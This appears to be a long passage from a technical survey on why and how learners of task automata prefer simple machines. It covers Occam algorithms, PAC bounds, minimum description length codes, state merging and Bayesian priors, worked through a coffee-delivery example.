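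One can turn a PAC learner into an Occam algorithm by training it on words drawn at random from the sample. Suppose the learner needs about 1/ε examples for error ε, and the sample has 10,000 words. With ε set to 1%, the learner uses about 100 words and, with high probability, mislabels at most 100 of the 10,000. The exception procedure corrects those, so the result fits the sample. If the learner is deterministic, the 100 words it used and the 100 it mislabeled determine the result. At ten bits per word, these 200 words take 2,000 bits, a fifth of the 10,000 bits needed to list the labels.

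In Board and Pitt's construction, the permitted size of the output also depended on δ, unlike in the definition of Blumer and colleagues. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed that dependence for the version of the theory that measures a class by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of words the class can label in every possible way.

Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) proved in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that DFAs have no polynomial-time Occam algorithm unless NP = RP, that is, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. By Board and Pitt's converse, there is no fast PAC learner that outputs DFAs either, unless NP = RP.

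The proof starts from a hardness result about approximation. For samples of total length N and any small constant η, it is NP-hard to tell whether some consistent DFA has N^η states or every consistent DFA has at least N^(1−η). Suppose an Occam algorithm outputs a DFA with at most (states of the target) × (length of the words) × √N states. The words in these samples have length proportional to log N. With η = 1/6, if a DFA with N^(1/6) states fits, the algorithm returns one with at most about N^(2/3) log N states, which is below N^(5/6) for large N. Otherwise, every consistent DFA has at least N^(5/6) states. The size of the output would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard. The same argument works for any other exponents the definition allows, with a smaller η.

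Neither kind of learner from the previous section is an Occam algorithm. The SAT search meets the size limit but not the time limit. RPNI, the greedy merging method, meets the time limit, so unless NP = RP, for any choice of constants its output must exceed the size limit on some samples. RPNI may still do well on the samples that agents collect, but the Occam theorem gives no reason to expect this.

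### Describing the output given the target

Li and colleagues sharpen the theorem by replacing the hypothesis's length with its conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the hypothesis when given the target as input. Their Occam algorithm must, with high probability, output a consistent hypothesis whose conditional complexity is less than m/f(m), where f(m) is the amount of compression and grows with the sample size m.

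The description of a hypothesis can refer to the target, even though nobody running the learner knows it, because the proof only has to count the hypotheses that the learner might output for one fixed target. If those hypotheses all differ only slightly from the target, there are few of them, however long each one is.

Their clearest example is a learner for conjunctions, such as "x₁ and not x₃". It starts with every possible requirement and deletes those that a positive example contradicts, so its output always contains all the requirements of the target. If the target mentions all but √n of the n variables, then given the target, one can describe the output by listing its requirements on the remaining √n. The sample size then grows with √n/ε instead of n/ε. For assembling human DNA from fragments, the same idea reduces the required sample by a factor of about 7.

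Something similar would help with automata over large alphabets. Suppose a learner's four-state machine over 64 events always differed from the designer's in at most five of the 256 transitions. Describing it would then take about 43 bits given the designer's machine, compared with 516 bits from scratch. But the smallest consistent machine isn't guaranteed to be this close to the designer's. In the coffee task, it may have a different number of states and count breaking a decoration as success.

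Li and colleagues also weaken the condition for the converse. It holds for any class closed under majority votes of three machines, even if the class cannot handle exceptions without much larger machines.

### Any code fixed in advance

The finite-class proof depends on how many machines H contains, not on how simple they are. The bound would still be 225 examples if H contained any other 2²⁸ machines instead of the four-state DFAs, such as fifty-state machines chosen at random, provided that one of them fits.

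The version with codes makes this plainer. Take any code for machines in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let L(h) be the length of the codeword for machine h. For such a code, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all machines is at most 1, so one can allot each machine a share δ × 2^(−L(h)) of the permitted failure probability. The argument from before then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every machine h that fits the sample has error at most

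(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A code that writes out transition tables gives machines with few states short codewords and therefore small error bounds, which resembles Occam's razor. But another code could give the one-bit codeword 0 to the three-state machine in which breaking a decoration completes the task, and put a 1 in front of the 28-bit table of every other machine. If the decoration machine fits 37 random examples, its error is at most 10% with 95% confidence. Any other machine must fit 231 examples for the same guarantee.

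This is correct because a machine chosen in advance rarely passes 37 random tests by luck, whatever its structure. The code only has to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, nine years before the Occam theorem. He wrote that complexity limits were incidental to his analysis and that an arbitrary set of equally many hypotheses would have given the same results. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Shalizi (2010) similarly objects to reading such results as a proof of Occam's razor, since a sparse set of long programs has the same kind of bound.

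The philosopher Daniel Herrmann pushed the argument further in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers as many hypotheses as an Occam algorithm but only the most complex ones. He argued that it needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that it is often ill-defined, because a hypothesis usually has infinitely many representations of growing length, so there is no most complex one to start from. They also argue that the Occam algorithm has the advantage of always including the target among its candidates, because its length limit is never below the target's length. An arbitrary set of candidates isn't guaranteed to include the target unless the designer knows something about the target.

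We can test both positions on DFAs with at most ten states, where "most complex" clearly means the machines that need all ten. The designer's coffee machine needs fewer, but it has a close imitation that needs ten. The imitation replaces "done" with a chain of seven accepting states, each leading to the next on any event, with the last leading to the trap. It mislabels a word only if more than six events follow the completed task, so it is never wrong if episodes stop at completion. A learner restricted to ten-state machines can therefore succeed here, as Herrmann would expect. But by the bound above it needs 791 examples, because there are so many ten-state machines. To reduce that to 225, it would have to choose a small subset of them in advance, so it could not use the sample to find a subset that contains the imitation.

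Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore see simplicity as a convenient way to organise the search. Size has a natural minimum, few machines are near that minimum, and a learner can raise the size limit until it includes the target. The loop that tries n = 1, then 2, then 3 does this. They agree with Herrmann that this gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They read Board and Pitt's converse as showing that an Occam algorithm exists for many learnable classes, but not that it beats other learners.

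### Sterkenburg's core argument

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, accepts most of these objections but still finds a justification for simplicity in the theory. He treats simplicity as a property of a *class* of hypotheses and measures it by VC dimension, the largest d for which the class can label some set of d words in all 2^d possible ways. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂ |H|, so the bound for four-state DFAs over three events is 28.

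His setting drops the assumption that the target belongs to the class. The learner picks a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample and aims to get within ε of the best hypothesis in the class. The central theorem of statistical learning theory is that this works for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and that the required sample grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The argument then runs as follows:

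1. A person facing a learning problem already has some knowledge of it, and writes this knowledge down as a class of hypotheses.
2. A good learning method is one with a guarantee of coming close to the best hypothesis in that class.
3. Such a guarantee exists only if the class has finite VC dimension, and it is stronger the lower the dimension is.
4. So the person has a reason to write the knowledge down as the simplest class that it allows.

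The last clause is necessary because a class with a single member has VC dimension 0 and the best guarantee, but is useless unless the person already knows the answer.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that no general preference for simplicity can be right, because for every problem where the simpler hypothesis predicts better there is another where it predicts worse. He added that the theory gives no advice on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg concedes both points. He accepts that they rule out an absolute justification, one that would hold whatever the world is like, and claims only a justification relative to what a person already believes. He thinks that is the kind worth having, since nobody begins an inquiry without beliefs.

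Domingos also doubted that VC dimension measures simplicity. The curves sin(αx), with one adjustable number α, look simple but have infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg answers that a family that can match so many patterns of data is complex in a legitimate sense. VC dimension also has the advantage of not depending on the language used to describe the hypotheses.

For automata, this only partly justifies the usual practice of minimising states. A designer who believes that a task needs at most four states has good reason to search only machines with four states or fewer, and a designer who knows which events are irrelevant has good reason to drop them. But once the class is fixed, all consistent machines in it have the same guarantee, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer the smallest. For example, it is the same for the designer's four-state machine and for a consistent three-state machine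 that counts broken decorations as success.

A preference for fewer states does appear if the designer sets no cap on size and considers the classes of one-state, two-state, three-state and larger machines together. This is structural risk minimisation, which Sterkenburg sketches as an extension of his argument. One can allot a share δ/(n(n + 1)) of the failure probability δ to size n, since these shares add up to δ. After 200 examples over three events, a consistent three-state machine then has an error of at most 8.7% and a consistent four-state machine an error of at most 12.7%, so a learner that minimises this bound picks the smaller machine.

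But these are upper bounds on error, and the designer's machine has zero error whatever its bound. The order of the bounds also comes from the shares, which someone had to choose beforehand. Sterkenburg likewise notes that the weighted sequence of classes is itself an assumption. He also warns that such guarantees describe how often the procedure succeeds over many samples, not the particular machine it produced.

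### When the agent changes the distribution

All these theorems bound the error on new words from the distribution that produced the sample. An agent that learns a task automaton then optimises its policy for that automaton, which changes the distribution.

Suppose the agent breaks a decoration in 1% of its episodes during random exploration. In about one in ten runs of 225 exploratory episodes, no decoration breaks, and the learner may return a machine in which d completes the task. If that machine is otherwise correct, its error on exploratory episodes is at most 1%, well within the guaranteed 10%. But an agent trained on it walks to the nearest decoration every time, so the machine is wrong about every one of that agent's episodes.

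The guarantee can be extended to new behaviour that makes no sequence of events more than r times as likely. The error then grows by at most a factor of r. Here r is at least 100, so keeping the error after training below 10% would require an error of 0.1% during exploration, which raises the number of examples from 225 to 22,404. If exploration never breaks a decoration, no number of examples is enough. An optimising agent is also worse than a random change in behaviour, because it looks for whatever the machine rewards, including what the machine rewards by mistake.

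The philosopher Kevin Kelly made the general objection in 2008 that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution those beliefs came from. He also objected that the usual account of overfitting depends on noise in the data, but this doesn't apply to the finite-class bound, whose proof assumes clean labels and needs randomness only in the choice of examples. Sterkenburg grants Kelly's points but treats them as limits on the scope of statistical learning theory as a whole, which is a fair defence of Sterkenburg's own argument. The first objection still matters for task automata, though, because they are learned in order to be acted on.

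JIRP partly avoids the problem because it keeps learning while it acts. The first time it breaks a decoration and earns 0, that true reward from the environment refutes the faulty machine, but the decoration is already broken. An agent that learned its automaton from a fixed set of traces and no longer receives true rewards cannot correct the error this way.

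## Two-part codes that weigh a machine against its data

The bounds in the previous section cover only machines that fit every example, so they cannot compare a four-state machine that gets two labels wrong with a nine-state machine that gets them all right. They also give no reason to restrict a machine when every example is a success, because a machine that accepts everything then fits perfectly. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, handles both cases by measuring a machine's size and its fit to the data, both in bits.

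### Codes and code lengths

A code assigns a string of bits, the codeword, to each thing a sender might want to describe. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts with sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program much shorter than the sequence can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so MDL methods search for regularity by searching for short descriptions.

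In the two-part version, the sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the first description in bits and L(D|H) the length of the second. An elaborate hypothesis can make the second part very short but has a long first part. A crude one has a short first part and leaves most of the data to the second.

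The receiver must be able to tell where the first part ends, so the code has to be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. Ordinary binary numbers are not prefix-free, since 1 is the beginning of 10. In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi construct a prefix-free code by listing the binary strings in order of length (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and numbering them from zero. To send a number whose string has k bits, the sender writes k ones, a zero and then the string. The numbers 0 to 4 become 0, 100, 101, 11000 and 11001. The receiver counts the ones before the first zero to learn how many more bits to read.

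### A DFA as a string of bits

If the sender and receiver have already agreed on the events c, o and d, the sender can describe a DFA with n states in three steps:

1. Write n − 1 in the integer code above.
2. For each state in breadth-first order, write the numbers of the states that c, o and d lead to.
3. Write one bit per state, 1 if the state is accepting and 0 if not.

In the designer's coffee machine, breadth-first order gives "nothing yet" the number 00, "has coffee" 01, "trap" 10 and "done" 11. The whole machine is then

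11000 010010 011110 101010 111111 0001

The first group gives the number of states, the next four are the rows of the transition table, and the last marks "done" as the only accepting state. The total is 33 bits.

With k events, steps 2 and 3 take kn log₂ n + n bits, the logarithm of the number of machines counted in the previous section. This comes to 1 bit for one state, 17.3 for three and 28 for four. Encoding the number of states adds 1, 3 and 5 bits respectively.

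Other codes are just as legitimate. Adriaans and Vitányi also encode the number of events and the initial state, and they number the accepting states last so that a single number identifies them all. Their total is about (kn + 4) log₂ n + 2 log₂ k bits, or 35 bits for the designer's machine. Grünwald regards the freedom to choose a code as the main weakness of the two-part method, because the same hypothesis can have a long codeword in one code and a short one in another.

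The second part, L(D|H), depends on what the learner has observed and what could have gone wrong. Three common choices lead to different winners.

### Noisy labels: list the exceptions

When some labels may be wrong, the sender can describe a machine and then list the words whose given labels differ from the machine's. The receiver knows the m words but not their labels, so he runs the machine on each word and flips the result for each word on the list. If the list has e words, it takes log₂(m + 1) bits to encode the number e and log₂ C(m, e) bits to identify the words, where C(m, e) is the number of ways to choose e words from m.

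With 100 words, encoding the number of exceptions, e, takes 6.7 bits for every machine, so it does not affect the comparison. Encoding one exception adds 6.6 bits, and encoding two adds 12.3. Going from four states to five adds 11.8. A learner that minimises the total therefore keeps four states if a fifth would remove only one exception, but adds the fifth if it would remove two.

A known error rate η gives a similar trade-off. Each wrong label then takes log₂((1 − η)/η) more bits to encode than a right one, which is 6.6 bits at an error rate of 1% and 3.2 bits at 10%. At 10%, adding a fifth state shortens the total code only if it removes at least four errors.

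This code has a drawback for agents that rarely succeed. Suppose six of 60 episodes of the coffee task succeed. A one-state machine that rejects everything takes 1 bit, and its six exceptions take 25.6, for a total of 26.6. The designer's machine makes no errors but takes 28 bits, so the learner selects the machine that rejects everything and treats all six successes as noise. With seven successes in 70 episodes, rejecting everything takes 31.2 bits, so the learner selects the designer's machine. A designer who trusts the labels should not allow exceptions.

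### Positive words: choose among the accepted ones

Some samples contain only successes, for example when an expert demonstrates the task. Adriaans and Vitányi note that the smallest DFA for such a sample is always the one-state machine that accepts everything, so finding it is trivial.

A two-part code can penalize this permissiveness. The receiver can use the machine to list the possible words, so the sender only has to identify one from that list. If the machine accepts ℓ words of the relevant length, this takes log₂ ℓ bits per word, so a stricter machine encodes each observed word in fewer bits.

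A successful four-event episode in the coffee task is one of 3⁴ = 81 possible words. The designer's machine accepts 18 of them, of which 9 complete the task at the second event, 6 at the third and 3 at the fourth. The three-state machine that requires c and later o, and ignores d, accepts 33.

| Machine | Machine bits | Words accepted | Bits per observed word | Total, 12 words | Total, 13 words |
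|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 81 | 6.34 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| c, then later o; d ignored | 17.3 | 33 | 5.04 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| Designer's machine | 28 | 18 | 4.17 | 78.0 | 82.2 |

Among these three, the machine that accepts everything has the shortest total code for up to 12 words, the designer's machine has the shortest from 13 words on, and the machine in the middle never has the shortest. The designer's machine takes 27 more bits to describe but encodes each word in 2.17 fewer bits, so its total is shorter only beyond 12.4 words.

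The number 13 depends on details of the code. Including the bits for the number of states raises it to 15. Adriaans and Vitányi treat the sample as a set of distinct words, which takes log₂ C(ℓ, N) bits for N words and lowers the number to 11.

The result also depends on which machines are compared. In one three-state machine, breaking a decoration spills the coffee, so d leads back to the start. This machine accepts the 26 words in which an o comes directly after a c, and its total code length is 17.3 bits plus 4.70 per word. That is shorter than the total for the machine that accepts everything from 10 words on, and the designer's machine gives a shorter total only from 21. In all eight words that the three-state machine wrongly accepts, a decoration breaks before the coffee arrives. Two-part codes can therefore recover a prohibition from successes alone, but only once the sample is large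 enough that the bits saved on the data exceed those needed to describe the trap state.

The search for the best machine is finite. After 13 words the designer's machine has a total of 82.2 bits, and the table alone of any nine-state machine takes 94.6 bits, so no machine with nine or more states can have a lower total. That still leaves about 2⁸⁰ eight-state tables to search.

Encoding each word in log₂ ℓ bits amounts to assuming that all accepted words are equally likely, which is rarely true of an agent's successes. If the agent always goes straight to the coffee and then to the office, every observed word begins with "co". A four-state machine that requires this beginning accepts only nine words. It takes 28 bits to describe, the same as the designer's machine, but encodes each word in one bit less. The learner therefore selects it at any sample size and treats the agent's habit as a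 rule of the task.

### Event sequences: add transition probabilities

A probabilistic automaton drops the assumption of equal likelihood. Each of its states assigns a probability to every possible next event and to the end of the episode, so the automaton gives each word a probability. According to Grünwald, there is then only one reasonable code for the data, with

L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

Frequent words get short codewords. Suppose that in the state "nothing yet" the agent fetches coffee with probability 0.9 and otherwise visits the office, and that in the state "has coffee" it goes to the office with probability 0.9, which ends the episode. The word "co" then has probability 0.81 and takes 0.3 bits, while "oco" takes 3.6 bits. The machine part also gets longer, because the sender must write down the probabilities, at perhaps ten bits each.

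Such a code can give a shorter total length to a machine with more states than the task needs. Suppose the agent next fetches coffee on half of 1,000 first visits to "nothing yet", but on 90% of 1,000 later visits, after it has found that the office alone earns nothing. A single state has to use the average of 70%, and encoding the 2,000 choices then takes 1,763 bits. With two separate states, it takes only 1,469. The extra state adds about 12 bits for its transitions and a few tens of bits for its probabilities, which is less than the 294 bits it saves. The larger machine therefore has the shorter total length, even though the two situations are equivalent in the task.

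de Marcken (1996), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, describes the same difficulty in learning a language from raw utterances. A child hears "eat your peas" and "clean your plate" but rarely "eat your plate", for reasons that have nothing to do with English. A learner that looks for patterns may explain this by storing "eatyourpeas" as a word. De Marcken's remedy was to represent every stored phrase by its parts, which makes the mistake less harmful. Task automata allow a more direct remedy when the agent sees rewards. The sender can take the events as known and describe only the rewards, so that the agent's habits no longer affect the code length.

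### When the rule reduces to the fewest states

Choosing the machine with the fewest states is MDL without the second term, L(D|H), which can be ignored under two conditions. First, the labels must be certain, so that a single wrong label rules a machine out. Second, the receiver must already know the words, so that the sender describes only their labels and accepting extra words does not lengthen the message. L(D|H) is then the same for all consistent machines, so MDL selects the one with the smallest L(H). Under the code above, L(H) grows with the number of states, so this is the smallest consistent machine.

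*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the MDL rule in a noise-free form, which is to choose the shortest predictor consistent with the data.

The 1,458 three-state coffee machines remain tied because the code uses 17.3 bits to describe each one. To break the tie, a designer would need either a code that gives some of them shorter codewords or data that take more bits to encode under some machines because of what those machines accept.

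If some labels are wrong, a learner that must match every label adds states just to reproduce the errors, and those states may make its predictions on other words less accurate.

### Grammar induction and state merging

Researchers have long used MDL for grammar induction, the problem of inferring a grammar from example sentences. *A minimum description length approach to grammar inference* (Grünwald, 1996) applied it to natural language. Most sequences of English words are not sentences, so a sender who first describes a grammar can then describe a long text in fewer bits. De Marcken used MDL to learn vocabularies from text without spaces, with no dictionary or labels. On Chinese text, the structure that one of his algorithms found matched 97% of the word boundaries and violated fewer than 1.3%.

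The usual search method for automata is state merging, which RPNI also uses. As *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) explains, a merge replaces two states with a new one that takes over all their transitions. If the new state has two transitions for the same event, the algorithm must merge their targets too. Merges can create cycles, which let the automaton accept infinitely many words. *Human in the Loop* (2017) notes that a learner can score candidate merges with a global criterion for comparing models. Description length is one such criterion.

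Scoring the coffee task this way separates merges that leave the set of accepted words unchanged from merges that enlarge it. The prefix tree for the designer's 18 words has 33 nodes, or 34 states with a trap for the missing transitions, and takes 553 bits. Merging the 18 final nodes into one state leaves 17 states and 225 bits. The automaton still accepts the same 18 words, so the merge saves 327 bits without lengthening the code for the data. A merge that raises the number of accepted words from ℓ to ℓ′ adds log₂(ℓ′/ℓ) bits to the code for each of the N observed words, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the code for the transition table by more than N log₂(ℓ′/ℓ) bits.

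Most practical algorithms do not calculate the second part, the code length of the data given the machine. Adriaans and Vitányi looked at several programs that compress an automaton or a similar graph, including evidence-driven state merging, a well-known improvement on RPNI. None of them explicitly estimated this length. They relied on heuristics, which often work but do not balance the two parts.

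### A shorter code need not mean a better model

State merging produces a sequence of machines with ever shorter total codes, but the search usually stops before it reaches the shortest one. Adriaans and Vitányi proved that shortening the total code may not improve the model, so the machine where the search stops may be no better than an earlier one.

Their measure of fit is randomness deficiency. For a machine that accepts ℓ words of the given length and a sample of d of them, it is

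log₂ C(ℓ, d) − K(D|M),

where K(D|M) is the length of the shortest program that prints the sample when given the machine. If the sample looks like a random choice from the accepted words, no program can do much better than a plain index into all possible choices, and the deficiency is close to zero. A large deficiency means that the sample has regularities that the machine misses.

In one example, the sample is half of the binary strings of length n that have an even number of ones. A learner starts with the prefix tree, whose deficiency is about zero because it records the sample exactly. It then finds the two-state parity machine, which accepts every string with an even number of ones. For n = 10, the example's formulas give a two-part code length of more than 9,000 bits with the tree and about 522 with the parity machine.

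If the sample is a random half, the parity machine fits as well as the tree and is far shorter. If the sample is the first half in alphabetical order, the deficiency of the parity machine is about 2^(n−1) bits, nearly the whole length of its data part. The parity machine then gives a much shorter total code than the tree but a much worse fit.

In this second case, a better machine needs only four states. The first half of the strings in alphabetical order are exactly those that begin with 0, so the machine can check for that 0 and then track parity. Its total under their code is about 34 bits. A learner that stops at the parity machine misses half of the rule, even though it has cut the tree's code by more than 90%.

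The problem is that the table code uses thousands of bits to describe the tree, which a short program could print, so almost any later machine looks like an improvement. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a step does improve the fit if it shortens the total by more than the number of wasted bits in the old machine's description plus a small logarithmic term. No learner can check this condition in general, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given machine.

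They also prove that the shortest two-part code overall gives almost the best fit, provided that the code describes models by their shortest programs, which a fixed table code for DFAs does not do. The guarantee covers only fit to the sample, not accuracy on new words. *Using MDL for Grammar Induction* (2006) proposes randomness deficiency as an independent measure of a theory's quality. The prefix tree scores perfectly on this measure by memorising the data, so low deficiency is useful evidence only for a machine that is also short.

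### Experiments on formal languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared MDL with the usual ways of keeping neural networks simple. They trained small recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in strings from six formal languages. All six languages require counting or nesting, so no finite automaton can recognise them. The experiments therefore test MDL on richer machines than DFAs.

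The data part was −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the training strings, as for a probabilistic automaton. The first part was the length of a description of the network's units, connections and weights. Abudy and colleagues wrote each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes few bits and 1117/50,000 takes many, even though it is smaller. The standard alternatives, L₁ and L₂ regularisation, penalise the absolute values of the weights and their squares. Neither penalises precision, so a network can store a lot of information in one small, very precise weight.

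For each language, the researchers had a "golden" network that matched the true probabilities. They put it into a population of random networks and let a genetic algorithm mutate and select networks for up to 25,000 generations. The table shows how far each resulting network's score on test strings was above the theoretical optimum, in percent.

| Language | MDL | L₁ | L₂ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
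| n a's, then n b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Nested brackets, two types | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL came closest in every row. Its networks took between 113 and 431 bits, compared with between 353 and 3,004 for the other methods. The other methods overfitted, fitting the training strings better than the golden network did but the test strings worse. In a second experiment, where the algorithm could change only the weights, MDL again did best or tied for best on every language, though all the methods were within 0.2% of the optimum on the two simplest.

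These results show that a search using the MDL objective keeps a correct solution it already has. They are weaker evidence that the search can find one, because the golden network was in the starting population. The tests were also small, with 500 training strings per language.

The two rows at 2.0% resemble the finding of Adriaans and Vitányi. For brackets of two types, MDL replaced the golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that needed 9 more bits to encode the training data. This shortened the total code by 243 bits, but the new network was slightly wrong. At that rate, the sample would have to be about 29 times larger before the golden network gave the shorter total. In the English fragment, the network that MDL chose had shorter codes than the golden network for both the network and the data, but it gave probability zero to some valid sentences.

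MDL is also hard to use with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the objectives around a correct network. L₁ and L₂ give smooth surfaces, while description length gives a very irregular one, because the weights are encoded as fractions and a tiny change in a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one. Abudy and colleagues therefore left MDL out of their gradient-descent experiment. When they started from the correct network's weights, training with L₁ or L₂ moved the networks away from the correct solution. For one type of bracket, the test gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L₁ and 4.4% with L₂. They tried only one strength for each penalty, although practitioners usually tune it.

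*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smooth description-length objective for Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The objective was tested on parity, which means telling whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. Every network fitted the training strings, so the test compared their accuracy on strings outside the training range. Ordinary training reached 56.4%. Training with the new objective from random starting weights reached 60.4%, with a network that took 2.8 million bits to describe. A network with hand-set weights took about 870 bits to describe and scored 100%.

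The right network thus scored far better on the objective, but the optimiser did not find it. Parity needs only a two-state DFA, whose table takes 6 bits. The exact search for automata would find this DFA on its second step, at n = 2.

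## Priors over the size and structure of automata

A two-part code selects the machine with the shortest total code length. Bayesian inference uses the same code lengths to give every machine a probability. It starts from a prior, the probability of each machine before any traces arrive, and ends with a posterior, its probability given those traces. A prior can penalise states, as the usual rule does, and can also favour certain transitions, sub-goals or prohibitions.

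### Code lengths as probabilities

In a prefix-free code, the sum of 2^(−L(A)) over all machines A is at most 1, so a designer can turn the code into a prior:

P(A) ∝ 2^(−L(A)).

Each extra bit in a machine's codeword halves its probability. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior by the likelihood P(D|A), the probability of the data if A is the true machine:

P(A|D) ∝ P(A) × P(D|A).

The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is L(A) + L(D|A), so the most probable machine also has the shortest two-part code. If the labels are certain, the likelihood is 1 for consistent machines and 0 for the rest, so inconsistent machines have zero posterior probability and the ratios among the others are the same as in the prior.

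The four labels of the coffee task show how much a single winner hides. About 1.9% of three-state tables fit those labels, compared with 2.9% of four-state tables, and the share approaches 1/16 as machines grow. Under the code that sends the number of states and then the table, three-state tables end up with 17% of the posterior. That is more than any other size has, but 83% goes to larger tables. (Some of these are small machines with spare states, so 17% understates the case for small machines.)

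The usual rule of choosing the fewest states is the limit of an increasingly steep size penalty. If the prior divides a table's weight by a factor b for each extra state and allows at most ten states, then as b grows, the posterior concentrates on the smallest consistent machines and weights them equally. For the coffee labels, b must be about 56,000 before three-state tables hold 95% of the posterior.

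### How steep the penalty must be

Halving the weight for each added state, instead of using a factor of 56,000, would favour large machines overall, even if the designer wanted a mild preference for small ones. This is because there are so many more large machines: with three events, there are n³ⁿ × 2ⁿ tables with n states.

| States | Tables | Total weight if each extra state halves a table's weight (three states = 1) | Total probability under the table code |
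|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.003 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 157,464 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 268,435,456 | 852 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 976,562,500,000 | 1,550,000 | 1/32 |

Each four-state table has half the weight of a three-state table, but there are 1,705 times as many, so their total weight is 852 times as large. Four-state tables also fit the four coffee labels slightly more often, which raises the ratio to about 1,350.

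The effect depends on how the learner uses the posterior. If it picks the single most probable machine, the halving prior still gives a smallest consistent one. If it samples a machine or averages predictions over all of them, larger machines dominate.

For k events, going from n to n + 1 states multiplies the number of tables by

2 × (n + 1)ᵏ × (1 + 1/n)ᵏⁿ.

A prior gives smaller sizes more total weight only if its penalty for each extra state exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that state multiplies the number of automata. With three events, the penalty must exceed 10.7 bits for the fourth state, 11.8 for the fifth and 15.1 for the tenth. With 64 events, it must exceed 209 bits for the fourth state. For n states and k events, the total penalty therefore has to grow at least as fast as kn log₂ n, so a fixed penalty per state is not enough. For example, if a prior divides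 the weight by 10,000 for each state, the total weight at each size with three events falls up to six states but rises without limit from seven on. The weights of such a prior have an infinite sum unless the designer also caps the size.

The table code avoids this problem because the length of a table exactly offsets the number of tables of that size, so the probability of each size depends only on the code for the number of states.

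### A preference for self-loops

A size penalty leaves the 1,458 smallest machines for the coffee task tied. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses a prior that distinguishes between them. Under this prior, each transition of a reward machine has probability 3/5 of looping back to its own state and 3/4 of giving no reward. The prior spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other states and rewards.

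With the self-loop preference, the three-state DFA that requires coffee and then the office, and ignores everything else, has 3.5% of the posterior, compared with 1/1,458, or 0.07%, under a uniform prior. The preference also shortens the encoding of prohibitions, because every transition out of a trap state is a self-loop. If both priors use the same code for the number of states, the designer's machine takes 10.7 more bits to encode than that three-state machine under the self-loop prior and 12.7 more under the table code.

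Topper and colleagues infer the machine from an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards. They assume the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's expected future reward and α measures how close to optimal the expert is. A candidate machine is likely if the expert's actions would have been good choices under it. They search by simulated annealing, which changes a few transitions at random and accepts worse machines less often as a "temperature" parameter falls.

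The paper reports tests on three gridworlds, one of them the coffee task with decorations. In that one, the expert averaged 0.55 per episode, and an agent trained on the inferred machine averaged 0.68. In a version with weak and strong coffee, the expert averaged 1.37 and the agent 2.0, and in a recharging task both averaged 1.0. The agent could beat the expert because the expert's actions were partly random. These scores measure how well the agent did in the same grid, which is weaker evidence than recovering the designer's machine would be. The paper reports no comparison with a uniform prior, only that the preference was useful in early experiments.

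Topper and colleagues gave the learner the correct number of states in advance. They call this a limitation and would prefer to learn the number. If the search moved between sizes, the prior would also need a size penalty steep enough to offset the number of possible machines, which grows with the number of states.

Bayesian methods for reward machines can also represent uncertainty about the current state of one machine, rather than about which machine is correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* keeps a probability for each state the agent might be in, because the agent's sensors are unreliable.

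### Templates for sub-goals and prohibitions

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) puts the prior on rules instead of transitions. Its tasks are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language that describes sequences using operators such as "always" and "eventually". Every formula combines three kinds of rule: conditions that must always hold (such as staying away from a threat), sub-tasks that the agent must complete, and the order of the sub-tasks.

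The prior includes each candidate rule of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. With five possible threats, a task that forbids all five is therefore 1,024 times as probable as one that forbids none. The prior thus favors more complex tasks over simpler ones, which may suit a designer who thinks missing a prohibition is worse than adding an unnecessary one.

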